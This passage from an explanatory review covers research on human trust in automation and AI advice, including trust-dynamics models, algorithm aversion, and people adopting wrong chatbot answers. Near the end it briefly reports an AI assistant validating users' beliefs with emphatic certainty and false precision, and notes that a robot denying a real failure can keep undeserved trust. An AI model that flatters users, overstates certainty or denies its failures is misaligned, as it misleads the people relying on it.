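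| Term | What it contributes to trust in trial t |
|---|---|
| φ₁T(t−1) | The part of the previous trial's trust that carries over |
| A₁P(t) | The plant's current performance (total output divided by total input), weighted by A₁ |
| A₁φ₂P(t−1) | The delayed effect of performance in the previous trial |
| A₂F(t) | A fault in the current trial, weighted by A₂, which is negative if faults lower trust |
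| A₂φ₃F(t−1) | The delayed effect of a fault in the previous trial |
| a(t) | Random variation |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that φ₁ is 0.6 and steady performance adds 3.2 points in every trial. Trust that starts at 8 then stays there, because 0.6 × 8 + 3.2 = 8. A fault that takes off 2 points lowers it to 6. If the fault has no delayed effect of its own (φ₃ = 0), trust recovers only gradually, to 6.8, 7.3 and 7.6 over the next three trials, even though the plant is working normally again.

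Because the equation has separate terms for performance and faults, it can also predict that trust will recover while a fault continues. If operators learn to work around a faulty pump, output rises, and the performance terms raise predicted trust. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the equation doesn't explain why these influences should be additive. The equation is also hard to apply outside the original experiment, because it needs a measure of performance and a record of every fault.

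### Trust compared with self-confidence

An operator who distrusts an automatic controller still has to decide whether she could do better herself. In John Lee's second experiment, trust and self-confidence together corresponded to how operators divided the work between manual and automatic control. A time-series model that included both, along with each operator's individual bias, accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. In his third experiment, these biases matched the operators' general attitudes towards automation. The percentages therefore overstate how well trust in a particular controller predicts its use.

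In 2006 Gao and Lee expressed the comparison as a subtraction, in which the preference for automation equals trust minus self-confidence. Leaving out random variation, trust changes as follows:

*new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × current belief in the automation's capability*

Self-confidence follows the same rule, using the operator's belief in her own capability. The number s sets how quickly trust and self-confidence respond. For example, an operator might start with trust of 7 and self-confidence of 5, so she uses the controller. After a lasting fault, she believes the controller's capability is only 3. If s is 0.25, her trust falls to 6, then 5.25, then 4.7, and she takes over after the third trial. A colleague with the same trust but a self-confidence of 6.5 would take over after the first trial.

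*The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000) compared automation with human partners in equivalent process-control tasks. In the first experiment, trust was related to how participants divided tasks between themselves and their partner. The relationship was similar for automated and human partners, but weaker for human ones.

### Repeating the milk plant experiment

Muir and Moray found that faith, the expectation that the pump would cope with future conditions, best predicted overall trust at first, then dependability did, and finally predictability. Muir had expected the opposite order, which is how trust develops between partners.

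Jieun Lee repeated the experiment at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, first with male students from various subjects and then with male and female engineering students.

| | Muir and Moray | Lee's first replication | Lee's second replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 | 12 (9 analysed) | 12 (10 analysed) |
| Bonus for performance | Yes | No | No |
| Best predictor of trust | Faith, then dependability, then predictability | Dependability throughout | Dependability, except for faith at the end of training |
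| Time on automatic | 12% | 64% | 27% |
| Milk pasteurised | 97% | 94% | 87% |

In the first replication, dependability accounted for 86% to 92% of the variation in overall trust, depending on the stage. The dependability question asked how far operators could count on the pump to do its job, which is almost the same as asking how far they trusted it, so these percentages are less impressive than they sound. The faith question asked them to predict how the pump would cope with other states of the plant, so the wording alone could make dependability the better predictor.

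However, Lee's questionnaire came from Muir and Moray, and their operators still put faith first. With so few people in each experiment, the disagreement could be due to chance, Lee's translation into Japanese or a real difference between the groups. FORRT's entry on *Trust in automation. Part II*, in an online atlas of replications, lists the published version of the first replication as failed. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022) called for further attempts in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, but their paper was not an independent check because Lee also worked on it.

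The replications also cast doubt on the link between trust and use, which matters more in practice than the order of faith and dependability. Trust correlated with time on automatic at 0.31 in the first replication, but at only 0.09 in the second, which was not statistically significant. Habit may be part of the reason. Of the nine people whose data Lee analysed in the first replication, three always used the automatic pump and three never did, whatever errors she introduced.

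Self-confidence didn't help much either. In the second replication, operators spent 31% of the time on automatic when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and 25% when their self-confidence exceeded their trust. The difference is in the direction John Lee's work would suggest, but it is small and comes from repeated ratings by the same ten people.

Jieun Lee suggests that her participants used the automatic pump more than Muir and Moray's because automation had become familiar since the 1980s. But the choice of participants may matter at least as much as the date of the study. Use of the pump differed by 37 percentage points between her two groups of students, but by only 15 between the engineers and Muir and Moray's operators.

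Her results also bear on calibration, because trust was more sensitive to a display that looked wrong than to a pump fault that did more damage. In the first replication, random errors in the display lowered average trust from 83 to 75 out of 100. A pump that constantly delivered too much had no clear effect on overall trust, although participants pasteurised less milk with it than with a pump that varied at random. The second replication showed the same pattern. In interviews after the first replication, nine of the twelve participants said they had noticed errors, but they couldn't explain how the display and control errors differed.

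Mistakes in the simulated milk plant couldn't make anyone ill, and Lee's participants knew they would face no consequences for them. Another study found that predictability was important to professional rail operators, and Lee contrasts her participants with these operators, who can't ignore minor errors. The plant experiments show that trust can change with faults, but they don't establish how quickly it would change in people who were responsible for an accident.

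### When people stop watching

Operators monitored automation less when they trusted it, both in Muir and Moray's work and in John Lee's fourth experiment. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied complacency, the neglect of such monitoring, in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Participants in a simplified flight task tracked a target and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The system sometimes missed malfunctions, which the participants had to notice and deal with.

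Participants whose system had constant reliability caught far fewer of its failures than those whose system alternated between high and low reliability. People have repeated reasons to check a system whose performance varies, but they can settle into a routine with a steady one.

Participants had little trouble catching the failures when monitoring the gauges was their only task. An operator with three jobs may neglect a gauge she would watch closely if it were her only job, so infrequent checking does not necessarily mean she trusts the system. Laboratory systems also have to fail fairly often for an experiment to produce data, so people may be even less prepared for a system that fails once in several years.

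### Alarms and silence

Joachim Meyer, a human-factors researcher who studies warnings, distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when it sounds, and reliance means taking no action while it is silent. Both count as reliance in the broader sense of acting on a system's output, so "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for the second.

A worker can have good reason to trust an alarm system's silence but not its alarms, or the reverse. For example, two gas detectors might each make 1,000 checks, with a leak present in 20 of them. The more sensitive detector catches 19 leaks but also gives 98 false alarms, so only 16% of its alarms are real. It stays silent in the other 883 checks and misses only one leak. The less sensitive detector catches 12 leaks and gives five false alarms, so about 71% of its alarms are real, but it stays silent during eight leaks. A worker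 has more reason to doubt the first detector's alarms and the second detector's silence. The worker may still want to respond to every alarm from both, since even a 16% chance of a gas leak is serious.

*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) tested whether people respond only to these two kinds of evidence, in which case false alarms would reduce only compliance and misses would reduce only reliance on silence. Students did a tracking task while a diagnostic aid helped them monitor a system. An aid that tended to miss problems seemed to affect only reliance on silence. An aid prone to false alarms affected both compliance and reliance, and it harmed overall performance more.

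One possible reason is that a false alarm interrupts people, while a miss can pass unnoticed. A nurse who keeps responding to false alarms may start to doubt the monitor altogether and check the patient even when no alarm sounds. Muir and Moray saw distrust spread similarly between functions of the same component.

### Guo and Yang's Bayesian model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, wanted to predict a person's trust without constantly interrupting them to ask for a rating. They based their model on earlier findings that trust depends on previous trust, that failures usually affect it more than successes, and that it stabilizes with repeated experience.

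The model represents a person's trust, from 0 to 1, as a Beta distribution. This is a spread of possible values whose shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b. The predicted trust is the mean of the distribution:

*trust = a / (a + b)*

Each success adds a fixed amount to a, and each failure adds a fixed amount to b. These amounts and the starting values of a and b differ from person to person.

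Suppose a warehouse worker's trust in a robot is a/(a + b), and she begins with a = 6 and b = 4, so her trust is 0.60. Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 3 to b. Five successes raise her trust to 11/15, or 0.73. One failure then cuts it to 11/18, or 0.61, which almost cancels the five successes. Eight more successes bring it to 19/26, just short of its level before the failure, and a ninth brings it to 20/27, or 0.74. If a failure added only 1 to b, three successes would have been enough to pass that earlier level.

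Trust becomes steadier as a and b grow. The new worker, with a = 6 and b = 4, has trust of 0.60, and a failure that adds 3 to b would lower it to 0.46. Someone with a = 60 and b = 40 also has trust of 0.60, but the same failure would lower it only to 0.58.

If the robot's reliability r stays constant, trust eventually settles at

*r × wₛ / (r × wₛ + (1 − r) × w_f)*

where wₛ is the amount that a success adds and w_f the amount that a failure adds. With equal amounts, trust settles at the robot's true reliability. The warehouse worker's trust in a robot that succeeds 80% of the time would settle at only 0.57, however long she worked with it. If trust and reliability were on the same scale, this would be a lasting failure of calibration. But she might have good reason to give failures more weight if one dropped crate costs more than several successful deliveries save.

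Guo and Yang tested the model on existing data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones and looked for threats in the drones' images. They had help from an automatic detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and they rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model predicted each person's ratings from the other 38 people's data and that person's own early ratings. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, lower than the errors of John Lee and Moray's equation and another earlier model.

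For most participants, the best-fitting weight was larger for failures than for successes. Guo and Yang identified three types of participant: "Bayesian decision makers"; "oscillators", whose trust kept swinging; and "disbelievers", who had little trust in the drones throughout.

The model makes strong assumptions. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues note that it requires the machine's ability to stay constant and the person to learn straight away whether each result was good or bad. After a long run of successes, predicted trust would fall slowly even if the machine suddenly broke. The model also adds the same amount to b for a missed threat as for a false alarm, although the alarm experiments suggest the two have different effects. Participants did all 100 trials in about an hour, for $10 and a bonus of up to $5, so the experiment doesn't show how trust develops over months at work.

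### Newer tests with robots and AI assistants

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports how people's trust in a robot changed after it succeeded, failed and apologized. Trust averaged 65.3 out of 100 after people had read about the robot but not yet worked with it. It rose to 76.5 when the robot delivered materials successfully and showed a happy face, and fell to 57.0 when it failed. After an apology with a sad face, trust recovered to 65.6, regaining 44% of the loss. In a second task, trust fell from 74.2 to 54.1 after a failure and regained 38% of the loss after the apology.

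Trust fell by 19.5 points after the first failure, having risen by only 11.2 after the success before it. This doesn't necessarily mean that people give failures more weight, because in Guo and Yang's model a person with high trust loses more trust after a failure than they gain after a success, even if both have equal weight. A version with equal weights, fitted to the rise from 65.3 to 76.5, would predict trust of about 58 after the failure, close to the 57.0 that people reported. Individuals may also differ widely from these averages. Since the apology came between two ratings, these figures alone can't separate its effect from that of a little time passing.

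*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) studied people who could send a delivery robot off on its own or control it by hand while they handled a second task. The researchers used a hidden Markov model, which treats trust as an unseen state that changes with events and affects people's choices. People were more likely to let the robot work alone when their estimated trust was high. This is partly because the model infers trust from those choices, but its estimates also corresponded to people's own trust ratings. After a failure, long explanations were the most effective way to restore trust, and denial best prevented its loss. A robot that denies a real failure may therefore keep people's trust when it ought to fall.

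Researchers have begun to test whether people revise their opinions of AI assistants after every result. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) uses data from 240 people who completed ten trials in each of three tasks: grammar, travel planning and answering questions about images. It analyzes whether feedback changed a person's reported belief about the AI separately from how that belief changed. In Guo and Yang's equation, by contrast, every success or failure shifts predicted trust at least slightly. If someone's ratings are 70, 70, 70 and then 50, a model of gradual learning may fit the average well but miss that the person ignored two results and reacted strongly to the third.

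## How much weight people give a machine's advice

The plant and drone experiments followed trust over many trials. To measure how far a single piece of advice moves someone, researchers often use a simpler design, in which a participant makes an estimate, sees the advice and then gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

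*weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)*

Suppose a woman guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, an algorithm estimates 160, and she changes her answer to 130. She has moved 30 of the 60 sweets towards the advice, so the weight she gives it is 30/60, or 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had kept her answer of 100 and 1 if she had adopted 160. A final answer of 170 would give a weight above 1, and an answer of 90 would give a negative weight. If the algorithm had also estimated 100, the weight would be undefined, because the formula would divide by zero. The measure therefore misses any extra confidence people gain when a machine agrees with them.

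The average weight can also mislead. If ten people all start at 100 and the machine advises 160, and five keep their estimate while five adopt the machine's, the average weight is again 0.5, although nobody chose a number in between.

### When a weight is too high or too low

Whether 0.5 is a good weight depends on how accurate the woman and the algorithm are. If their errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the weight that makes the final estimate most accurate is:

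*best weight = (own error)² / ((own error)² + (advice error)²)*

Here "error" means the typical size of a miss (strictly, the root mean square). If the woman typically misses by 20 sweets and the algorithm by 10, the best weight is 400/500, or 0.8. Her final estimates would miss by about 9, slightly less than the algorithm's. With a weight of 0.5 they would miss by about 11, so she would do better to copy the algorithm. If she missed by 10 and the algorithm by 20, the best weight would be 0.2, and 0.5 would be far too much. The formula changes if she and the algorithm tend to make the same mistakes.

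People typically move only about a third of the way towards another person's advice, according to research cited in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). That is too little when the adviser is as accurate as the person being advised. But few people know how large their own errors or an algorithm's are, so they have to judge accuracy from whatever results they have seen.

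### Aversion after seeing an algorithm err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested how seeing such results affects people's choices. In the first of its five studies, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They used real application data, such as test scores and interview quality, to forecast each student's success as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts.

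One group first saw the model's forecasts and the true results for 15 students. Another group made their own forecasts and saw the true results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would decide their bonus for ten more students. The bonus was $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than they were. This also happened when people forecast how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, where their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even these people chose the model less often than people who had not seen its results, although the difference was not statistically significant in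 the smaller of the two airline studies.

In the first study, people who hadn't seen the model's results rated their confidence in it at about 3.1 out of 5, compared with about 2.6 for those who had. People's confidence in their own forecasts was between 2.5 and 2.7, whether or not they had seen how badly those forecasts did. Those who had seen the model's results were about equally confident in the model and in themselves, and most of them bet on themselves.

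Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because participants had read that thoughtful analysts had built a sophisticated model, and then saw it miss by about 23 percentiles on average. But their own forecasts missed by nearly 27, and they should have based their choice on that comparison. They may not have noticed the difference, because only about 18% of the model's forecasts and 14% of their own were close enough to earn a bonus. The difference was easy to see in the airline task, however, and aversion persisted in the larger airline study among people who had seen the model do better.

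The all-or-nothing choice may also make aversion look stronger than it is in daily use. Someone who would give the model a weight of 0.45 when revising an estimate had to give it no weight if she chose her own forecasts. One proposed remedy is to let people adjust an algorithm's forecasts.

### Appreciation, and what may explain the difference

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured the weight of advice and found that laypeople gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. This held for numerical estimates about an image and for forecasts of songs' popularity and romantic attraction. Appreciation in this sense means giving an algorithm more weight than a person. People who gave an algorithm a weight of 0.4 and a person 0.3 would show appreciation even if the algorithm's advice warranted 0.8.

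Whether people had seen errors explains much of the apparent conflict. Logg and colleagues point out that the 2015 paper is about what people do after seeing an algorithm err, but other researchers have cited it as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general. The 2015 data support the narrower reading. In the first study, people who had seen no forecasts were more confident in the model (3.04) than in themselves (2.70), and the gap was wider in the larger airline study (3.75 against 2.92).

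People's use of an algorithm's advice also depends on whose judgement it would replace. Logg and colleagues found that appreciation weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people bet on the model more often when the alternative was another participant's forecasts than when it was their own, though this compares separate experiments. Self-confidence probably explains part of this, as it did for the plant operators. When the researchers paid for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, people became more confident in their own forecasts and less likely to choose the model, while their confidence in the model hardly changed.

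The kind of task is a less certain explanation. People might prefer algorithms for numerical problems and humans for personal ones, but that would not explain a preference for algorithms in forecasting romantic attraction. In medicine, *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) reanalysed data from Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), who had claimed that people always prefer a human provider to an AI. The reanalysis found that people preferred the human only when the two had equally good records, and clearly preferred the AI when they knew it had done better. Some apparent differences between tasks may therefore come from what people know about performance. Such knowledge doesn't persuade everyone, though. *In Praise of Computation* found people about equally divided between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings. Many moved towards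 the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not.

Experts tend to give algorithms less weight. In Logg and colleagues' last experiment, professionals who regularly make forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than laypeople did. Experts who know more than an algorithm should give its advice less weight, but these professionals discounted it too much, which made them less accurate. Dietvorst and colleagues mention a similar result from 1986, in which people with expertise relied less on an algorithm and performed worse.

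### Wrong answers from a language model

Calculating the weight of advice requires a person's first estimate, and people often turn to an AI assistant because they don't have one. They may then have to decide whether they know enough to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues studied this decision in five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in a cartoon, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult Step 3.5 Flash, a language model like those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers had picked questions that this model nearly always got wrong.

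People without the AI answered "I don't know" or the equivalent 36% of the time in the first experiment and 44% in the second, compared with 6% and 3% for people with access to it. The other three experiments added payments for half the participants, who earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining to answer. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

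| | No AI, no money | AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"I don't know"** | | | | |
| Study 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Study 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Study 4 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |
| **Correct** | | | | |
| Study 2 | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 | 27% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Without money at stake, accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2% across these three studies. The AI therefore led some people to give up answers that would have been right, and also led people to guess when they would otherwise have declined to answer. In Study 3, the share of wrong answers rose from about 40% to nearly 90%.

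From the second experiment on, everyone who asked for advice on a question saw one of three stored answers to it. Two of the 18 stored answers, a green turtle and a football kit of white shirts with blue details, at least partly match the researchers' own list of acceptable answers, although the researchers call all 18 incorrect. Someone who copied every answer would therefore get up to 11% right. People with the AI scored close to that when no money was at stake, so many of them probably copied nearly every answer.

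Only Study 2 measured confidence. With no money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 among people who worked alone and 75.9 among those with the AI. Little of this gap is due to people who declined to answer, who would be expected to report low confidence. Even if all of them had marked zero, the average for actual answers without the AI would have been only about 36.

### What money changed

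Financial incentives made people more careful with the AI. When people could choose whether to ask for its advice, those with incentives asked on an average of 4.93 of the six questions in Study 2, compared with 5.44 without incentives, and on 4.53 compared with 5.27 in Study 3. In all three studies, incentives raised the accuracy of people with the AI by 5 to 7 percentage points. In Studies 3 and 4, incentives also made them decline to answer slightly more often, but still far less often than people without the AI.

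Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would do less to encourage "I don't know" answers when the AI was available, but they found no good evidence of this in any of the three studies. The stakes were small, but under the payment rule, the average participant in Study 3 would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions without the AI and about 36 cents with it.

Under the same rule, answering is worthwhile whenever a person is more likely to be right than wrong. In Study 2, people who had the AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5, so answering made sense given what they believed, but they were wrong to believe the AI. The researchers suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. People could equally have kept the same threshold and trusted the AI too much, and the researchers accept that their data can't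 separate these explanations.

The researchers chose questions that the AI got wrong, so people could not have gained by deferring to it. For the same reason, the results don't show the average effect of using AI, which depends on how often the AI is right. Three newer models the researchers tried all failed the hardest question but often got the others right. Participants also got no feedback and had no particular reason to think that the AI was bad at film trivia. Someone who had found such assistants right nine times in ten could sensibly have followed this one's advice and would still have answered incorrectly.

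### "Cognitive surrender"

To estimate an average effect, researchers need to know how people respond to both right and wrong advice. In the preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) randomly varied whether the advice was right or wrong in three experiments with 1,372 people. They used seven questions from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

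Participants could consult ChatGPT, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the correct answer to some questions and confidently give the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people consulted it on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

People without the AI answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with it answered 71.0% correctly where the AI was right and 31.5% where it was wrong. The AI was wrong on about half the questions, so they averaged about 51%. Confidence rose from 65.3% without the AI to 77.0% with it, a larger increase than in accuracy.

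If people always responded to right and wrong advice as they did here, access to the AI would raise their average accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 36% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, their average accuracy would be about 67%. The real benefit of a reliable AI would probably be a little smaller than these figures suggest, because people who rarely see it fail may check it less, as the flight-task participants did when their automation had constant reliability.

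Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender", and contrast it with handing over part of a task while still thinking about the result. Across their experiments, when people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73.2% of the time. Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender. People rejected the wrong answer and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but also answered incorrectly 7.1% of the time.

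The count of wrong answers adopted from the AI includes people who had already thought of the same answer, and people who checked the AI's explanation and found it convincing. In the first experiment, participants adopted the AI's wrong answer on about 42% of all the questions where it was set to be wrong, including those where they never consulted it. But they scored only 14 percentage points lower on these questions than people working alone, so about two-thirds of the adopted answers probably replaced ones that would have been wrong anyway. Asking participants for their own answer first would have shown which answers the AI changed, but it would also have made them think before consulting it.

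It is also unclear how much of this is new. Shaw and Nave describe surrender as a broader disposition than automation bias, but they measured people following wrong advice, which is the same behaviour as the commission errors that Skitka's students made decades before ChatGPT. The experiments do not show that a chatbot's conversational manner causes this behaviour, because Shaw and Nave did not test the effect of human-like cues, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

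### Time pressure, incentives and trust

In the second experiment, a 30-second limit lowered the accuracy of unaided answers from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the limit, people who used the AI regularly still got 71.3% right when the AI was correct, but only 12.1% when it was wrong.

In the third experiment, some participants were paid 20 cents for each correct answer, entered in a lottery, and told after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers than the control group did. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 45.5% of the time, compared with 30.7% in the control group.

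Much of this improvement came from better reasoning in general. On the one question that each person answered without the AI, accuracy was 64.2% in the group given money and feedback and 42.4% in the control group. Wrong advice therefore left the paid group about 19 points below its unaided level, compared with 12 points for the control group. There is no sign that money and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice, though one unaided question per person is too few to show that they increased it.

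The experiment also can't separate the effect of money from that of feedback, which showed people directly that the AI made mistakes. The film studies suggest that money has some effect of its own, since accuracy rose modestly without feedback. They also provide some independent support for Shaw and Nave's main result, because accuracy was again lower and confidence higher with a different AI and a different kind of question.

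Shaw and Nave found that participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. They measured trust with three items based on the Jian scale. In the first experiment, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. Tests of the scale have mostly lacked this kind of link between ratings and behaviour. But participants rated their trust after the task, so having just relied on the AI for several answers may have led some to rate it higher.

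## The effect of perceived authority

People sometimes follow a machine for reasons that have little to do with how often it has been right. One reason is perceived authority, the standing a person gives a system. A person may assume the system is an expert, see it as entitled to give orders, or work for an institution that penalizes people for going against the system's output.

Suppose a hospital pharmacist thinks a patient should get 10 mg of a drug, a dosing program recommends 20 mg, and she enters 20. She may have changed her mind because she assumes the program knows more than she does. She may still think 10 is right but believe the program decides doses on her ward. Or she may want to avoid having to justify an override on a form and answer questions if the patient then does badly. The hospital's records would look the same in all three cases.

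The pharmacist may also have good reason to trust the program, for example if it was right in nearly all their disagreements over a year. To separate the effect of perceived authority from that of justified trust, researchers have to vary one and keep the other fixed.

| Source of authority | What researchers vary | What they keep the same | Result that points to authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumed expertise | Whether the advice seems to come from a machine or a person | The advice, and what people know about the adviser's accuracy | People follow the same advice more under one label |
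| A role that gives orders | Whether the machine is in charge or only makes a suggestion | The machine, its record and the request | People comply more with the order, even if they think it is wrong |
| An institution | What happens to people whose overrides turn out badly | The machine, its record and the advice | People accept outputs that they privately think are wrong |

Few experiments meet these conditions fully. Accuracy is particularly hard to control for, because a label can affect how accurate people expect the advice to be. Someone who has read that AI systems interpret scans better than doctors has a reason to give more weight to advice labelled "AI". To address this problem, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 Danish primary care physicians a diagnostic signal of fixed accuracy and varied only whether it appeared as an AI prediction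 or as the result of a common dipstick test.

### The same advice under two labels

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, asked 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight patients from chest X-rays. Each case came with a suggested diagnosis, which was right for six patients and wrong for two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some doctors read that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

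Radiologists rated the advice as worse when it carried the AI label. The label made no significant difference to the other doctors' ratings or to either group's diagnoses. Both groups did, however, perform better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, radiologists by about 40% and the other doctors by about 38%. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors misdiagnosed both cases in which they received inaccurate advice. Some of them might have made the same mistakes without advice, but there was no unaided group for comparison.

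The radiologists' lower opinion of the AI therefore didn't make them noticeably less reliant on it. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings didn't reflect what the radiologists thought. The study could also have missed a modest effect of the label on diagnoses. Among the doctors who weren't radiologists, a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the label had no effect.

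In a study of teachers, the label did affect decisions, but only when the advice was wrong in one direction. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist stated which answers were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. Others saw one correct answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. A label attributed the suggestion to either a colleague or an AI grader, and the teachers then gave their own mark. The table shows how far, on average, their marks were from the fair mark.

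| | Suggestion from a colleague | Suggestion from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh (suggested 5, fair mark 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Lenient (suggested 5, fair mark 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

A teacher who copied the suggestion would be 3 points off. When the suggestion was harsh, teachers' average error was 46% of those 3 points if the suggestion was attributed to a colleague and 53% if it was attributed to an AI.

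These averages differ by 0.20 points, which makes the error about 14% larger with the AI label. Goulas and colleagues report 22% because their estimate rises to 0.30 points after they adjust for the teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted estimate runs from about 0.10 to 0.50, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

For lenient marks, the difference between the labels was not statistically significant. The interval was wide enough to include effects in either direction as large as the one for harsh marks. But when the researchers analysed all the teachers together, they found that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient suggestions.

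The checklist gave teachers all the information they needed, so they had no good reason to defer to anyone's expertise. This makes the experiment a better test of authority than the X-ray study, in which an unsure doctor might sensibly take advice. The checklist also made the task easier than real marking, where teachers have to judge the answers themselves. Since no group marked the exercise without a suggestion, the results don't show how much of the error came from the suggestion itself. Some teachers may have thought 7 was fairer than 8.

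The researchers' explanation of the label effect is less convincing than their evidence that the effect exists. After marking, teachers rated the supposed grader on qualities such as ability and responsibility. The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. For harsh marks, perceived ability accounted for 73% of the effect and perceived responsibility for 47%, but these figures come from separate analyses and can't be added together. The researchers take this to mean that teachers let the AI's harsh marks stand because they thought it more competent than a colleague. But teachers rated the colleague's ability higher than the AI's, whether the marks were harsh or lenient. And because teachers gave these ratings after marking, they may have based their ratings of ability on how much they had already agreed with the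 grader's mark.

The teachers had a mildly negative view of AI grading in general. On a scale from −5 to +5, their willingness to let AI grade averaged −1.03, and their rating of its ethical acceptability averaged −1.33. In both experiments, at least some professionals thought less of the AI than of a human, but there was no clear sign that they relied on it less.

### Confident and fluent wording

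A chatbot can seem expert because of how it writes, even without a lab coat or job title. Confident wording is a good reason to believe an answer if the chatbot is more often right when it sounds confident. If it is right 90% of the time when it writes "certainly" and 50% when it writes "possibly", users should take the wording into account. If it writes "certainly" in both cases, users can't tell from the word which answers are more reliable, and anyone persuaded by it is responding only to the appearance of expertise.

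To measure the effect of wording, researchers would have to show people the same answer from the same system in confident and hesitant versions. Neither Marcoccia and colleagues, who used film questions, nor Shaw and Nave, who used reasoning questions, made this comparison.

People may not always prefer a confident adviser. Gaube and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred advice that indicated uncertainty. In medicine, *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* hypothesizes that a doctor's mistaken first diagnosis can steer a language model towards the same mistake, and that the model's confident reply then seems to confirm the diagnosis. The paper doesn't test this on doctors.

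*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. The study examined cases in which Claude might have given users a distorted view of reality. In these cases, Claude most often validated what users already believed, sometimes with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "100% certain". The next most common problem was false precision, or giving specific answers to questions that nobody could answer so exactly. Most of these users were looking for validation, so the conversations can't show whether the emphatic wording persuaded them or whether a plain "yes" would have satisfied them just as well.

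### Following a robot out of a building

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues tested whether people would follow a robot in an apparent emergency. The robot, controlled by a hidden researcher, first guided each participant to a meeting room. It did this badly for half of the 26 participants. In some cases, according to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, it led people into the wrong room and travelled in a circle twice before entering the right one.

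Once the participant was in the room with the door closed, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When the participant opened the door, the robot was lit up in red and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the door the participant had come in by, which had exit signs.

All 26 people followed the robot, but only 13 of them had seen it perform badly. Even if one in five people would refuse to follow a robot they had seen perform badly, all 13 would still follow it in about 5% of experiments of this size. In some smaller, exploratory tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in. Robinette told R&D World that only three of 42 participants used the marked exit.

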